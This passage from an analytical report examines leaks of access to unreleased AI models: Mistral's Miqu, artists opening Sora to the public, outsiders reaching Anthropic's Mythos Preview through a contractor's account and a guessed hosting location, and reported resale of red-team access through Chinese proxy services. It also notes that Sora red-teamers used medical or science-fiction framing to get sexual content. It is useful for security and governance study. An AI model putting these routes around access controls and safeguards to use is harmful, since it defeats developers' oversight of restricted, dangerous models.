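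All of this suggests that Mistral made good use of the leak, but not that the company arranged it. Mistral was deliberately holding back its best model. As Willison noted in *Mixtral of experts*, it had released Mixtral openly but kept Mistral Medium closed. A staged leak would have undercut its closed-model business, and blaming a customer was an awkward way to attract others. Mowshowitz called the episode embarrassing and pointed out that Mistral had announced no plans to prevent another one.

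Users in the *Performance* discussion offered a third explanation, that Mistral could not demand removal because copyright does not cover model weights. The law on this was unsettled, but Meta had sent its notice anyway.

The model's age is the better-supported reason Mistral chose to leave the files alone, because it fits the dates. Publicity probably explains the tone of Mensch's comments.

### An agreement with a company, a copy with an employee

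Mistral gave early access to selected companies, whereas Meta had approved individual researchers. Choosing companies seems safer because a company has a reputation to protect and can be sued for breaking a contract. Mistral has not published its terms with early-access customers, but they presumably restricted sharing, since Mensch called the release a leak.

Those terms bound the customer, but it was one of the customer's employees who shared the files. That person had much less to lose from a damaged relationship with Mistral and may never have read the agreement. Each customer chose which of its staff could copy the model, and Mensch's statement gives no indication that Mistral had vetted this employee or knew before the leak that they had a copy. In its plans for investors, Mistral had also proposed giving full access to its best closed model to integrators, firms that install software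 for other businesses. Such firms could put the files within reach of more people whom Mistral had never met.

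## Why did artists open OpenAI's Sora to the public?

On November 26, 2024, a group of artists testing Sora, OpenAI's unreleased video generator, opened it to anyone on the internet for about three hours. They were protesting a testing program they saw as unpaid work and free publicity for the company. Unlike Meta and Mistral, OpenAI kept its model on its own servers, so it could stop the leak by cutting off access. It cut off every artist in the program, although most had taken no part in the protest.

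### What OpenAI offered the artists

OpenAI presented Sora in February 2024 with a web page of sample videos and gave no release date. It then offered free access to selected visual artists, designers and filmmakers. By December, more than 300 people from over 60 countries had sent Sora more than 500,000 requests, according to OpenAI's *Sora System Card* (2024), a report on the model's testing and safeguards. That averages roughly 1,700 requests per person, so at least some of them used the tool heavily.

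In March, OpenAI published their first impressions on a web page, *Sora* (2024), where seven artists and studios showed videos and praised the tool. The director Paul Trillo wrote that he felt "unchained" as a filmmaker for the first time. That year, the Tribeca film festival in New York showed five short films by alumni who had used Sora through early access.

The protesters said testers were not paid, and OpenAI did not dispute this. Testers got unlimited use of the tool and could enter a competition to have their films screened.

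The artists and OpenAI described the testers' role differently. In *Dear Corporate AI Overlords*, the open letter that accompanied the protest, Elwes, Akten and colleagues wrote that OpenAI had promised to make them "early testers, red teamers and creative partners". But OpenAI treated artists and red-teamers as separate groups in its system card. Its external red-teamers worked in nine countries from September 2024 and tested more than 15,000 generations. They tried to get past Sora's safeguards and found, for example, that medical or science-fiction settings made it easier to obtain sexual content.

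The difference may have contributed to the dispute. Artists who had heard they would be red-teamers as well as creative partners could reasonably have expected OpenAI to welcome criticism.

### Three hours on Hugging Face

The protesters, who called themselves Sora PR Puppets, built a web app on Hugging Face. When a visitor typed a description of a video, the app sent it to Sora's API with credentials that OpenAI had issued for testing, so visitors didn't need an OpenAI account.

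Tibor Blaho, a developer who examined the app's code, found that it connected directly to OpenAI's API with fixed login data, according to The Decoder's *Artists leak OpenAI's Sora video model to protest unpaid work* (2024). The app offered clips of up to 10 seconds at up to 1080p. Demand soon overloaded it. Jake Elwes, one of the organizers, later counted 217 videos, compared with the half million requests that the invited testers had made.

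TechCrunch, in a report carried by the newsletter 1440, found that the app had stopped working by 12:01 p.m. Eastern time. The protesters wrote that OpenAI had suspended early access for all artists after three hours. An OpenAI spokesperson told Goldman that the company had "temporarily paused user access while we look into this" (*OpenAI's Sora video tool was leaked by a group of artists*, 2024). OpenAI gave no public reason for suspending everyone. It may not have known at first whose credentials the app was using, or may have feared that other testers would do the same.

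OpenAI declined to confirm to The Verge that the leak was genuine, according to PetaPixel's *OpenAI’s Sora Video Generator is Leaked Online by Angry Artists* (2024). It almost certainly was, since OpenAI suspended access for hundreds of testers and had no reason to do that over a fake.

The artists leaked access to Sora, but no model weights left OpenAI. The only code they posted was for their own app, and their account page, Hugging Face's *PR Puppets*, listed that app and no models or datasets. Some headlines nevertheless said that artists had leaked the Sora model, and Artnet's *Artists With Early Access to A.I. Tool Release Blistering Open Letter* referred to leaked code for Sora.

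### Who took part?

Seventeen artists, duos and collectives signed the letter by name, followed by "other anonymous Sora testers". They included Elwes, Memo Akten, Maribeth Rauh, Joel Simon and the duo Operator. Gizmodo's *Artists Stick It to ‘AI Overlords’ and Leak OpenAI’s Sora Video Generator* counted 16 authors, while The Washington Post, as summarized in OODA Loop's *OpenAI hits pause on video model Sora after artists leak access*, reported that about 20 artists with access had protested. By the Post's count, the protesters were less than a tenth of the program.

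It is less certain that everyone involved had their own access. Data Phoenix's *OpenAI's Sora may have been leaked by a group of early testers* reported only that the group included at least two members of the program. Writing two weeks later in *Art in the Cage of Digital Reproduction*, Elwes (2024) described the participants as "artists and activists" and said the letter's other organizer was an anonymous hacktivist. Elwes also credited several editors whose names are not on the letter. The app could in principle have run on a single tester's credentials, so the number of signatures doesn't indicate how many people shared theirs.

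### The charges and OpenAI's replies

The protesters' first complaint was that hundreds of artists were finding bugs, giving feedback and experimenting for free for a company worth $150 billion. OpenAI replied that participation was voluntary and that nobody had to give feedback or use the tool.

The artists were objecting to who benefited, not to being forced to work, so that reply did not answer them. OpenAI's system card supports their complaint. The company wrote that testers' requests had informed improvements to the model's behavior, and that it had drawn on data from the program for its safety evaluations. A tester who never sent feedback could still have supplied useful material just by using Sora. In return, the artists got free use of an expensive tool that almost nobody else could try. Whether this was a fair exchange depends on how much an artist wanted the tool, and the protesters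 had evidently decided that it was not.

Second, the protesters accused OpenAI of "art washing", meaning that it was using their participation to present Sora as good for artists. The charge had force because many artists accused AI companies of training models on their work without permission. heise's *Criticism of OpenAI* explained the term as using art to defuse criticism. OpenAI did not address the term in its statement, but said that artists had helped it choose which features and safeguards to work on first, and that AI could be "a powerful creative tool".

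Every artist on the web page from March is enthusiastic, which shows that publicity was at least one purpose of the program. Their praise may have been sincere, but the public had no comparable way to hear from disappointed testers. According to The Washington Post, as cited in Tech.co's *Artists Leak OpenAI Sora Model in Protest at “Unpaid Labor”* (2024), companies tightly control early testers' feedback, and harsh criticism rarely becomes public.

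The protesters also objected that OpenAI's team had to approve every output before an artist could share it. OpenAI told The Decoder that artists only had to use Sora responsibly and not share confidential details while it was in development. The company did not say whether it required approval for outputs.

Both descriptions could be accurate. If the agreement treated videos from an unreleased model as confidential, artists would have needed permission to post them, so the duty of confidentiality would have worked as an approval rule. OpenAI's published terms for safety testers are broad enough to have this effect, but the company has not published the artists' agreement. OpenAI was also still working on safeguards against fake videos of real people, which could justify checking videos for harmful content but not holding one back because it made Sora look bad. Nobody has shown that OpenAI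 held back a video for that reason.

The protesters also complained that OpenAI rewarded only a few artists. OpenAI would screen films by some artists, chosen through a competition, which the protesters considered "minimal compensation" compared with the publicity the company received. OpenAI replied that it would continue to support artists through grants, events and other programs.

The competition was probably Sora Selects, a showcase of short films. RightsTech's *Sora Heralds a New Form of Filmmaking* (2025) reported that it featured 10 artists and teams and that OpenAI had invested $3 million in the initiative. The report does not break down that sum, but if much of it reached the artists, "minimal" was the wrong word for what the winners received. The report does support the complaint about how few were chosen, since 10 winners among more than 300 testers is about 3%.

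The protesters did not object to AI as an artistic medium, and wrote that OpenAI probably wouldn't have invited them if they had. They recommended four video generators that artists could run themselves: CogVideoX, Mochi 1, LTX Video and Pyramid Flow. They also asked toolmakers to pay artists fairly and hoped that OpenAI would become "more open, more artist friendly", but they did not name a fee or propose new contract terms.

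In *Reply to Dear Corporate AI Overlords Letter*, the blogger Boucher (2024) had some sympathy for the protesters but asked why they had signed up. He argued that software companies have long relied on unpaid testers and that an invitation to artists is obviously part of a publicity campaign. His objection weakens any claim that OpenAI tricked the artists, at least if the terms were clear from the start. It is a weaker answer to the claim that the terms were unfair, because people can knowingly accept a bad deal and later try to change it. Boucher also wanted companies to find ways to pay artists for their help.

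### What did other testers think?

The clearest public disagreement with the protest came from André Allen Anjos, a musician who records as RAC and had access to Sora. He told The Washington Post that most artists in the program were "excited about being involved". According to Engadget's *OpenAI suspends access to Sora video generation tool after artists protest*, he also said the protesters did not reflect most participants' views.

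Anjos was probably right about the numbers, since only about 20 people joined the protest. But most testers' silence is weak evidence that they were satisfied. A confidentiality agreement limited what Anjos could say, and other testers presumably faced similar limits. They also knew they might lose their access and any future work with OpenAI if they criticized it openly. There is no public survey of the program's members, and Anjos could speak only from his own conversations.

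Some testers continued to work closely with the company. Will Selviz and Manuel Sainsily made the short film *Protopica* with Sora. The film earned them a place in Sora Selects, and they discussed it at an OpenAI Forum event. They had good reason to value the program, but they were among its few winners, so the complaint about rewards did not affect them.

The protesters said little to the press after the letter. One of them was at first willing to take questions from Artnet, but the group decided against it and referred the magazine back to the letter. Artnet had asked whether they feared repercussions, whether OpenAI could legally stop them from sharing their videos, and whether a public release of Sora would end their complaint that OpenAI was acting as a gatekeeper.

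Elwes's December 9 account emphasized copyright more than the protesters' letter, which had mentioned training data only briefly and focused on how OpenAI ran the program. Elwes asked why artists shouldn't use OpenAI's intellectual property if OpenAI could use theirs. This justification is broader because it would apply to almost any AI company, however well it treated its testers. Elwes also called the program "prescriptive" and said that legal and creative restrictions had limited it.

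### The public launch and the end of Sora

OpenAI released Sora to paying ChatGPT users on the day Elwes published that account, less than two weeks after the protest. The company does not appear to have announced new terms or payment for its artist testers before then. The launch made the dispute over early access less pressing, because subscribers in most countries where ChatGPT operated could now use Sora without an invitation.

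The protest probably did not cause the launch. The Decoder had already noted reports that a faster version was coming, and Blaho's analysis suggested that the app used a variant called "turbo". OpenAI announced the product as Sora Turbo in *Sora is here* (2024). It could make clips of up to 20 seconds, twice the limit in the protesters' app.

The testers' feedback did influence the product. Artists had told OpenAI that a visible watermark got in the way of their work, so the company let paying users download videos without one but kept hidden data in each file identifying it as Sora's. OpenAI also concluded that artists needed more freedom with some sensitive subjects than it would allow in ChatGPT. It attributed both lessons to nine months of early access and did not mention the protest.

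OpenAI kept using small groups of testers for riskier features. At launch, only a few invited testers could make videos of people from uploaded images (Associated Press, *OpenAI releases AI video generator Sora but limits how it depicts people*, 2024). OpenAI also released Sora 2 by limited invitation at first, according to its *Sora 2 System Card*. A later partnership with Tribeca offered chosen filmmakers production money and mentoring as well as access. This was closer to what the protesters had asked for, but the partnership also served only a few people, and nothing published connects it to the protesters.

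OpenAI launched a standalone Sora app in September 2025, and critics soon objected to the realistic fake videos that people made with it. OPB's *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora, the viral AI video app* (2026) reported that the company restricted videos of figures such as Martin Luther King Jr. only after families and an actors' union protested. On March 24, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would discontinue Sora. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Discontinues Support for Sora, Winds Down Disney Deal* (2026) reported that a planned partnership with Disney also ended.

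OpenAI told Engadget that it was shutting down Sora because demand for computing power was growing and the research team would concentrate on simulating the physical world for robotics (*OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app*). It did not give the artists' complaints as a reason. The app and website closed on April 26, and OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* gave September 24 as the closing date for the API.

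### Leak, protest or whistleblowing?

The event was a leak because the group gave strangers access that OpenAI had not authorized. The letter and Elwes's account show that it was also a protest. Several participants signed their names, whereas the people who leaked LLaMA and Miqu stayed anonymous.

The case for calling it whistleblowing is weaker. A whistleblower exposes evidence of wrongdoing, and the group came close to this when it disclosed the approval rule in its letter. Opening Sora to strangers added no evidence, because nobody could learn from a 10-second clip whether OpenAI controlled what artists published or how it chose winners. The testers' agreement, or an email in which OpenAI refused to approve a video, would have been much better evidence, but the group published neither.

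Opening the tool achieved things the letter alone could not have. It showed that at least one person in the group had access, and it attracted far more attention than a complaint about a testing program normally would. Since February, the public had seen only sample videos and occasional demonstrations. Now people could try their own prompts and, for the first time, judge Sora without relying on OpenAI's selection. Developers who read the app's code also learned about the "turbo" variant, preset visual styles and possible unannounced features, so the event was a small information leak too.

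Some of the attention gave OpenAI more of the free publicity that the protesters had objected to providing. Users posted their clips on X and called the results "incredible", and news sites repeated their praise. The protesters would probably have accepted this, since they had never claimed that Sora was a bad tool.

Marc Rotenberg, who directs the Center for AI and Digital Policy in Washington, told Goldman that the leak was "deeply ironic" because OpenAI's founders had intended its research to be open to all. He thought people should celebrate what the artists had done, given that original mission. His argument is about OpenAI's history and does not settle whether testers who accept confidentiality terms may break them. The protesters had a reasonable complaint about the exchange they were offered, but they could have made most of it by publishing their letter without opening Sora to the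 public.

### A program that depended on goodwill

OpenAI had selected people whose reputations could help Sora, and it rewarded most of them with access and the hope of exposure. In return, it expected them to keep what it shared with them secret. These rewards gave artists a strong reason to follow the rules if they enjoyed the tool and wanted to work with the company again, but a weak one if they had come to see the program as exploitation.

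The protesters had already accepted losing access, the obvious penalty for breaking the terms. Elwes wrote that they had decided to "burn their tokens", giving up Sora and any future OpenAI programs. Confidentiality rules may also have made the leak more likely. If artists believed that criticizing the program in public would break their agreement, they had less reason to stop at criticism.

Most of the program's members kept to the terms, as OpenAI had assumed they would, whether or not they agreed with them. About 20 members who had lost their goodwill toward the company still had working credentials and broke the terms.

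## How did outsiders reach Anthropic's restricted models in 2026?

In April 2026, a group that looked for information about unreleased AI models got access to Claude Mythos Preview, reportedly on the day Anthropic announced it. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor. In June, a trade publication reported that someone had sold access to another unreleased Anthropic model within hours of testers receiving it. The evidence for the April leak is good, although most of the detail comes from one anonymous source. The June sale is still only an allegation. Both cases involve access to a model, as the Sora leak at OpenAI did, and nobody has reported that any weights leaked. Unlike Sora, though, Mythos was a model that Anthropic considered too dangerous to release.

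### Why Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing on April 7, 2026. It described Mythos as a general-purpose model whose coding skill also made it very good at breaking software. Anthropic wrote that models could now surpass "all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting security flaws. In the preceding weeks, the company had used Mythos to find thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws unknown to a program's own developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another, in the video software FFmpeg, was 16 years old, and automated tests had run the faulty line of code five million times without catching it.

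According to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026), Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos to search overnight for flaws that would let an attacker run code on someone else's machine. By morning they had working programs that exploited such flaws. Anthropic expected these abilities to spread soon and wanted defenders to fix flaws first. It did not plan to offer Mythos Preview to the public, but it hoped to release other models of the same class once it had safeguards that could detect and block their most dangerous outputs.

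OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did not accept this reasoning and called Anthropic's promotion of the model "fear-based marketing", according to *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Mozilla gave Anthropic's claims some outside support when it said it had used a preview of Mythos to find and patch 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox, though Anthropic could still have oversold the model. Either way, the publicity made Mythos an obvious target for people who collected news of unreleased models.

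Anthropic gave more than 50 organizations access to the model. These were 11 named partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. News reports often gave the total as about 40, which left out the named partners. Many of the partners had already been using the model for several weeks. Anthropic promised participants up to $100 million in free use, after which they would pay $25 per million tokens sent to the model and $125 per million tokens it generated. The program grew in June, and in October Anthropic moved its members into a broader program for security professionals.

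People outside the Glasswing partners could also reach Anthropic's unreleased models. Anthropic uses a small number of outside vendors to help develop its models, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic probes unauthorized access to its advanced Mythos AI model* (2026). The April leak reportedly came through one of these vendors, and nothing published suggests that the vendor was a Glasswing partner.

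### How the April leak reportedly happened

Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) made the leak public on April 21, two weeks after the launch. It relied on documents and a person familiar with the matter, who asked not to be named for fear of reprisal. The Next Web reported that the group also supplied screenshots and demonstrated the model live. The demonstration is good evidence that the group had access that day, but much weaker evidence of when the access began or how the group obtained it. On those points, the public has mainly the source's word.

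The group's members met in a private channel on Discord, a chat service. They looked for details of unreleased models, partly by running bots that searched sites such as GitHub for material developers had left exposed. Until then, their hobby had reportedly been collecting leaked information.

Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* quotes the original report at length. According to these extracts, one member of the group had done contract work evaluating Anthropic's models for another company, which the reporters did not name for security reasons, and had permission to use models and software for that work. The group made an educated guess about where Anthropic hosted Mythos from how it had named the locations of earlier models. A data breach at Mercor, a startup that helps several leading developers train their models, had revealed those naming patterns.

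The Discord group does not seem to have broken into Mercor. Quiroz-Gutierrez attributed that breach to other hackers. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* traced it to a breach at LiteLLM, which makes software for connecting applications to AI models. It also repeated an allegation, first reported by TechCrunch, that LiteLLM's troubles involved fake security credentials from another supplier, Delve. If this account is right, information about Anthropic's systems leaked because of weaknesses at companies Anthropic may never have dealt with directly.

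The contractor's permission probably mattered more than the lucky guess that several headlines emphasized. Knowing the address of a server that hosts a restricted model should not be enough to use the model, because the server should also check whether the account has permission for that model. If the source described events correctly, an account meant for evaluation work got past that check. Either nobody had limited the account to the models its holder was evaluating, or the limits did not work. The Next Web similarly concluded that the group had exploited a gap between Anthropic's controls on its own systems and those at the vendor.

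It is unclear how the other members connected. The group used the contractor's credentials, according to The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*, but the extracts mention only the person's "access". The contractor might have shared a login with the others or sent requests on their behalf. Both would be access leaks, but in the second case the requests would have come only from someone Anthropic had reason to recognize.

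The extracts also suggest that the contractor and the anonymous source were the same person. If so, the source was well placed to know what happened but also had a reason to present the group as harmless. The source said the members wanted to play with new models, not cause havoc, and had avoided cybersecurity prompts. They had asked Mythos to do things like build simple websites. But the source said they chose these tasks to try to avoid detection by Anthropic, so their restraint was at least partly a precaution.

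According to the source, the group had used Mythos regularly since April 7 and still had access when the story came out. That means Anthropic either failed to notice the group for two weeks or noticed but did not shut it out. Tech Brew's *Random Discord group got Anthropic Mythos before CISA* (2026) reports that the group had the model before CISA, the federal agency that helps protect American infrastructure from cyberattacks. The source also claimed that the group could use many other unreleased Anthropic models. If so, the weakness was not specific to Mythos and may have existed before its launch.

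### What Anthropic confirmed

An Anthropic spokesperson said the company was investigating "a report claiming unauthorized access" to Mythos Preview through one of its vendor environments. The company said it had no evidence of any effect on its own systems or of access beyond that environment. The table compares these statements with the source's account.

| Question | What Anthropic said in April | What Bloomberg's source said |
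|---|---|---|
| Did outsiders use Mythos? | It was investigating a report that they had | Yes, regularly since April 7 |
| Where did they get in? | The report concerned one vendor environment | Through a contractor's access, plus a guess about the model's location |
| Did they reach anything else? | No evidence of access beyond that environment | Many other unreleased Anthropic models |
| What did they use Mythos for? | No public account | Simple websites and similar tasks |
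| Had the access ended? | No public account | No, as of April 21 |

The spokesperson confirmed an investigation, but not the leak. Still, Anthropic did not dispute the report, and it named the kind of system involved, which it would have had little reason to do if the claim looked false. The two accounts could also both be true. If the vendor needed several unreleased models for its evaluation work, the group could have used all of them without leaving the vendor's environment.

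Anthropic had a legal reason to emphasize a vendor's systems, though the emphasis may also have been accurate. The company was suing the US Department of Defense for blacklisting it as a supply-chain risk, and its case rested partly on the claim that it strictly controls access to its most capable models, as The Next Web pointed out. Particle.news' *Anthropic Probes Unauthorized Access to Mythos During Restricted Trial*, a summary of other outlets' coverage, described the environment as separate from the systems that serve paying customers.

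The outcome of the investigation does not appear to be public. In late April, VKTR reported that Anthropic had not confirmed whether it knew exactly how the group got in, whether it had cut off the access, or whether anyone had used the model's hacking abilities, and later news coverage does not seem to answer these questions. Anthropic presumably did not leave the access open after April 21, when it was widely known in the industry.

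The closest thing to a later account is Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a collection of cases that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Only one of the misuse cases involved a Mythos-class model or a related Fable model, and it was a case of illicit distillation, in which someone trains a model on another model's answers without permission. This is mildly reassuring about what happened in April. However, Anthropic chose the cases as notable examples, not as a complete list, and might not have included people who built websites with a model they should not have had.

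### The Oceanus reports

The second case began on June 3, 2026, when people who follow AI releases noticed that an unfamiliar model name, claude-oceanus-v1-p, had appeared in the Claude Console, the website where developers manage their use of Anthropic's models. Red-teamers reportedly got access to the model at about the same time. TestingCatalog (2026), which tracks unreleased AI products, thought Oceanus was a successor to Mythos Preview and that the "-p" in its name meant a preview version under evaluation.

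According to *Anthropic's Claude Oceanus-v1-p Opens to Red Team Testing* (Cyber Security News, 2026), an unidentified person reportedly resold API access to Claude Oceanus-v1-p within hours of the model reaching red-teamers. The person used a proxy service based in China and charged $16 per million input tokens. Anthropic then reportedly paused access for the broader group of red-teamers while it investigated.

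By June 5, Anthropic had not announced a model called Oceanus, or said on the record that anyone had resold access or that it had paused testing. VPN Central's *Rumored Claude Oceanus Model Sparks Red-Team Leak Questions* found no official documentation, price or product page for the model, and recommended treating the sale and the pause as allegations.

This is sound advice, because the evidence is much weaker than in April. The Cyber Security News article did not name the seller, the proxy service or the people who reported the sale, and it described nothing comparable to the screenshots and live demonstration. TestingCatalog described the model's appearance in the Console and some of its output, but did not mention a sale.

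By June 5, users on X were sharing pictures and three-dimensional scenes that they attributed to Oceanus. If the images were genuine, at least some information had leaked, but a red-teamer could have made them with a legitimate account and passed them on, so they do not prove that anyone bought access. Nor do they disprove the pause, since somebody could have saved them on June 3. Even a proxy service's listing for the model would prove little, because some of these services secretly supply a cheaper model than the one they advertise, and a rumored model that few customers have used would be easy to fake.

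Anthropic released two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, on June 9, six days after the name Oceanus appeared. Oceanus was plausibly a test version of one of them. The date fits, and TestingCatalog had expected a launch later in the month, reasoning that releases usually follow red-team access by a week or two. The release makes it more believable that Oceanus existed, but adds no evidence of a sale. Anthropic does not appear to have confirmed the sale or the pause in any later news report.

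The reported pause was separate from Anthropic's shutdown of Mythos 5 and Fable 5 later that month. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026), the shutdown followed a June 12 White House directive that barred foreign nationals from using the models, rather than any reported resale by a red-teamer.

### How proxy resellers make money

A proxy reseller sells strangers the use of someone else's API account. The customer sends a request to the reseller's server, which forwards it to the developer under an account the reseller controls and passes back the answer. The developer sees a request from the account holder and may never learn who wrote it.

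The trade in Claude depends heavily on Chinese customers. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, and cites national security in its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*. Developers in China therefore have to get around the ban to use Claude. In one office building in Beijing's Haidian district, an area full of universities and technology companies, six of about 30 tenants sold access to Claude and other American models, an occupant told The Information for *How China’s Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market*.

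The total size of the market is uncertain. *80,000 relay servers help users in China* (Markovic, 2026) gave a figure of 80,000 in its headline but "over 10,800" in its summary, and the lower number is safer to use. In October, *Underground market for Anthropic's Claude surges in China to circumvent blockage* (IANS, 2026) described the trade as expanding rapidly.

Resellers often sell access to Claude for far less than Anthropic charges. Zilan Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, found it on sale for as little as a tenth of the official price. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese grey market sells Claude API access at 90% off* summarized the methods that Qian found behind such prices. Some resellers use stolen credentials, so somebody else pays Anthropic's bill. Some substitute a cheaper model for the one the customer ordered. Resellers also record customers' requests and the model's answers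 and sell them as training data, which may be how they profit from customers who pay very little. The services operate openly on the shopping site Taobao, the messaging app Telegram and GitHub.

AI companies are among the buyers of that data. In September 2026 Anthropic accused seven Chinese laboratories of distilling Claude on a large scale, and some of them had bought transcripts of users' conversations from resellers, according to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026). Earlier that year Anthropic had accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fake accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its models.

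Laboratories of this kind are eager to use the newest model. Anthropic released a new version of Claude while it was watching MiniMax's campaign, and reported that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that version within 24 hours. A laboratory that eager might pay well for access before a release.

This helps explain the reported price of Oceanus, which the table compares with other prices per million input tokens. Prices for the public models come from *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (Nolan, 2026), which reports that Mythos 5 and Fable 5 cost twice as much as Opus 4.8, the next most advanced model.

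| Model and seller | Price per million input tokens |
|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 from a reseller at a tenth of the official price | $0.50 (calculated) |
| Opus 4.8 from Anthropic | $5 |
| Mythos 5 or Fable 5 from Anthropic, from June 9 | $10 |
| Oceanus from a proxy reseller, as reported on June 3 | $16 |
| Mythos Preview from Anthropic, after the free credits | $25 |

Cyber Security News called $16 significantly higher than Anthropic's standard prices for businesses, which is true of Opus 4.8 but not of Mythos Preview, since the price for Glasswing participants was higher. The resellers' own prices are a better comparison. If they sold Opus 4.8 at the deepest reported discount, they charged about 32 times as much for Oceanus. The difference probably reflects scarcity. Anyone with a foreign account can offer Opus, so resellers compete by cutting prices. Only a red-teamer, or somebody using a red-teamer's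 credentials, could have offered a genuine connection to Oceanus, and customers had no legal way to buy it.

This gives a tester a financial motive that the leakers of LLaMA, Miqu and Sora are not known to have had. Suppose a developer gives a tester free use of a model, and a reseller sends 100 million input tokens through the tester's account in a day. At $16 per million, customers would pay $1,600 for the input alone, and neither the tester nor the reseller would pay for the computing. The reseller already has customers, so the tester would not have to find any. Nobody has reported how much Oceanus access the seller sold, what the seller charged for output or how the proceeds were divided.

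Access is also better suited to repeated sale than weights are. Someone who buys a file of weights can copy it and give it away, so the seller may soon have to compete with free copies, whereas a buyer of access has to pay for every request. But the business lasts only until the developer cuts off the account, and a reseller has to advertise an unreleased model to sell it. In the reported case, the offer attracted public attention within hours.

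### What Anthropic took for granted

The April leak depended on a contractor using access outside its intended purpose. Anthropic or its vendor had good reason to let the contractor use unreleased models, since evaluating a model requires using it, but it was a mistake to rely on the contractor to open only the assigned ones. The "least privilege" rule, which Charnock and colleagues recommend for outside evaluators, is meant to prevent this. If the account had worked only for the assigned models, the group could not have used it to reach Mythos, even if they guessed its location correctly.

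It is unclear who should have set that limit. The vendor ran the environment, but Anthropic decided which of its models a vendor could reach. The Next Web concluded that the vendor's security and Anthropic's governance of the model had both failed, which seems fair on the public evidence.

Anthropic chose Glasswing's participants carefully but did not take the same care with everyone who could reach the model. David Lindner, the security chief at the software company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak "was bound to happen" with so many people at the partner companies involved. The reported leak, however, came through a vendor, from someone who had contracted with another company for the work. Mistral's model had leaked in much the same way, through someone Mistral had probably never assessed.

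If the June report is true, Anthropic also wrongly assumed that vetted testers would not sell their access. Vetting can establish that a red-teamer is a real person with the right skills and no obvious ties to an attacker. It is less likely to reveal whether that person would take money from a reseller, particularly if no one has offered them any before. The seller may not have been a red-teamer, since resellers are known to use stolen credentials. In that case, the tester would have been careless. Either way, Anthropic reportedly suspended the broader group, so red-teamers who had followed the rules lost their access too, as most of the Sora artists had.

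## What harm did the leaks do, and what did they make possible?

There is little evidence that any of these leaks caused serious harm. The LLaMA leak helped hobbyists run a capable language model at home months before Meta allowed it, and the leaked model was probably used in some sexually explicit chatbots. Miqu gave hobbyists a better model, and the Sora app produced a few hundred short videos. Nobody has publicly linked the outsiders' use of Mythos to an attack, but the records of that use are not public.

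A leak's effect is the difference between what happened afterward and what would have happened without it. Developers often publish comparable models within months, so a leak mainly changes how soon the public gets a model's abilities. Getting them a few months early made little difference with models that wrote text, but it may matter much more with models that can break into computers.

### What the LLaMA leak added

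LLaMA leaked about four and a half months before Meta released Llama 2 openly, which is a rough measure of how much time the leak saved. That figure may be too low, because Meta might have restricted Llama 2 if LLaMA had not already spread, or too high, because a better open model from the United Arab Emirates was available by June.

Some of the best-known early work on LLaMA probably did not need the leak. On March 13, 2023, ten days after the torrent spread, researchers at Stanford University announced Alpaca, a version of the smallest LLaMA model trained to follow instructions. In *Alpaca*, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) reported that they used an OpenAI model to write 52,000 examples for less than $500, then trained LLaMA on them for three hours on eight A100 chips for less than $100. In a blind comparison, the team's student authors preferred Alpaca's answers 90 times and the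 OpenAI model's 89 times. The researchers did not say how they got LLaMA, but they presumably had Meta's permission, since they followed its noncommercial license and asked Meta for guidance before sharing their own weights.

The leak mattered more for llama.cpp, which Georgi Gerganov, a developer in Bulgaria, released on March 10. The program stored each weight in four bits, which shrank the 7-billion-parameter model to about 4 gigabytes and the 13-billion-parameter model to just under 8. In *Large language models are having their Stable Diffusion moment*, Willison (2023) described running both on a laptop within a day. He had expected to wait years to run a model of that quality on his own computer.

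Gerganov released llama.cpp (2023) without Meta's weights and told users to obtain them themselves. Approved researchers had permission to do so, but most hobbyists did not, so llama.cpp's early popularity probably depended on the leak. Willison's *Stanford Alpaca, and the acceleration of on-device large language model development* records what people did over the next few days. One person got the smallest LLaMA model working on a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer, at ten seconds per token. Another released Dalai, which let people start LLaMA with two short commands. On March 13 someone ran LLaMA on a Pixel 6 phone at 26 seconds per token, and by the next day an older Pixel 5 was producing one token per second.

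People with leaked weights could soon build on authorized research. Stanford published Alpaca's training data and method, so anyone with a leaked copy of LLaMA could make a similar model for about the price of the computing. Withholding Alpaca's weights therefore did little to keep such models from the public.

The software has outlasted the leaked weights. Willison predicted in March 2023 that, unless Meta relaxed its license, LLaMA would mostly just show that home computers could run such models. In February 2026, when Gerganov's company joined Hugging Face, Willison (2026) wrote that it was "hard to overstate" Gerganov's influence on locally run models. The leak was only partly responsible for that influence. Gerganov had already written a similar program for Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model, and would probably have adapted another language model before long. The leak gave him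 a better model to work with and a large audience that wanted to use it.

### Were the early predictions right?

When LLaMA leaked, the cybersecurity researcher Jeffrey Ladish warned of "loads of personalized spam and phishing attempts", as The Verge reported. He called the open release of such models a terrible idea.

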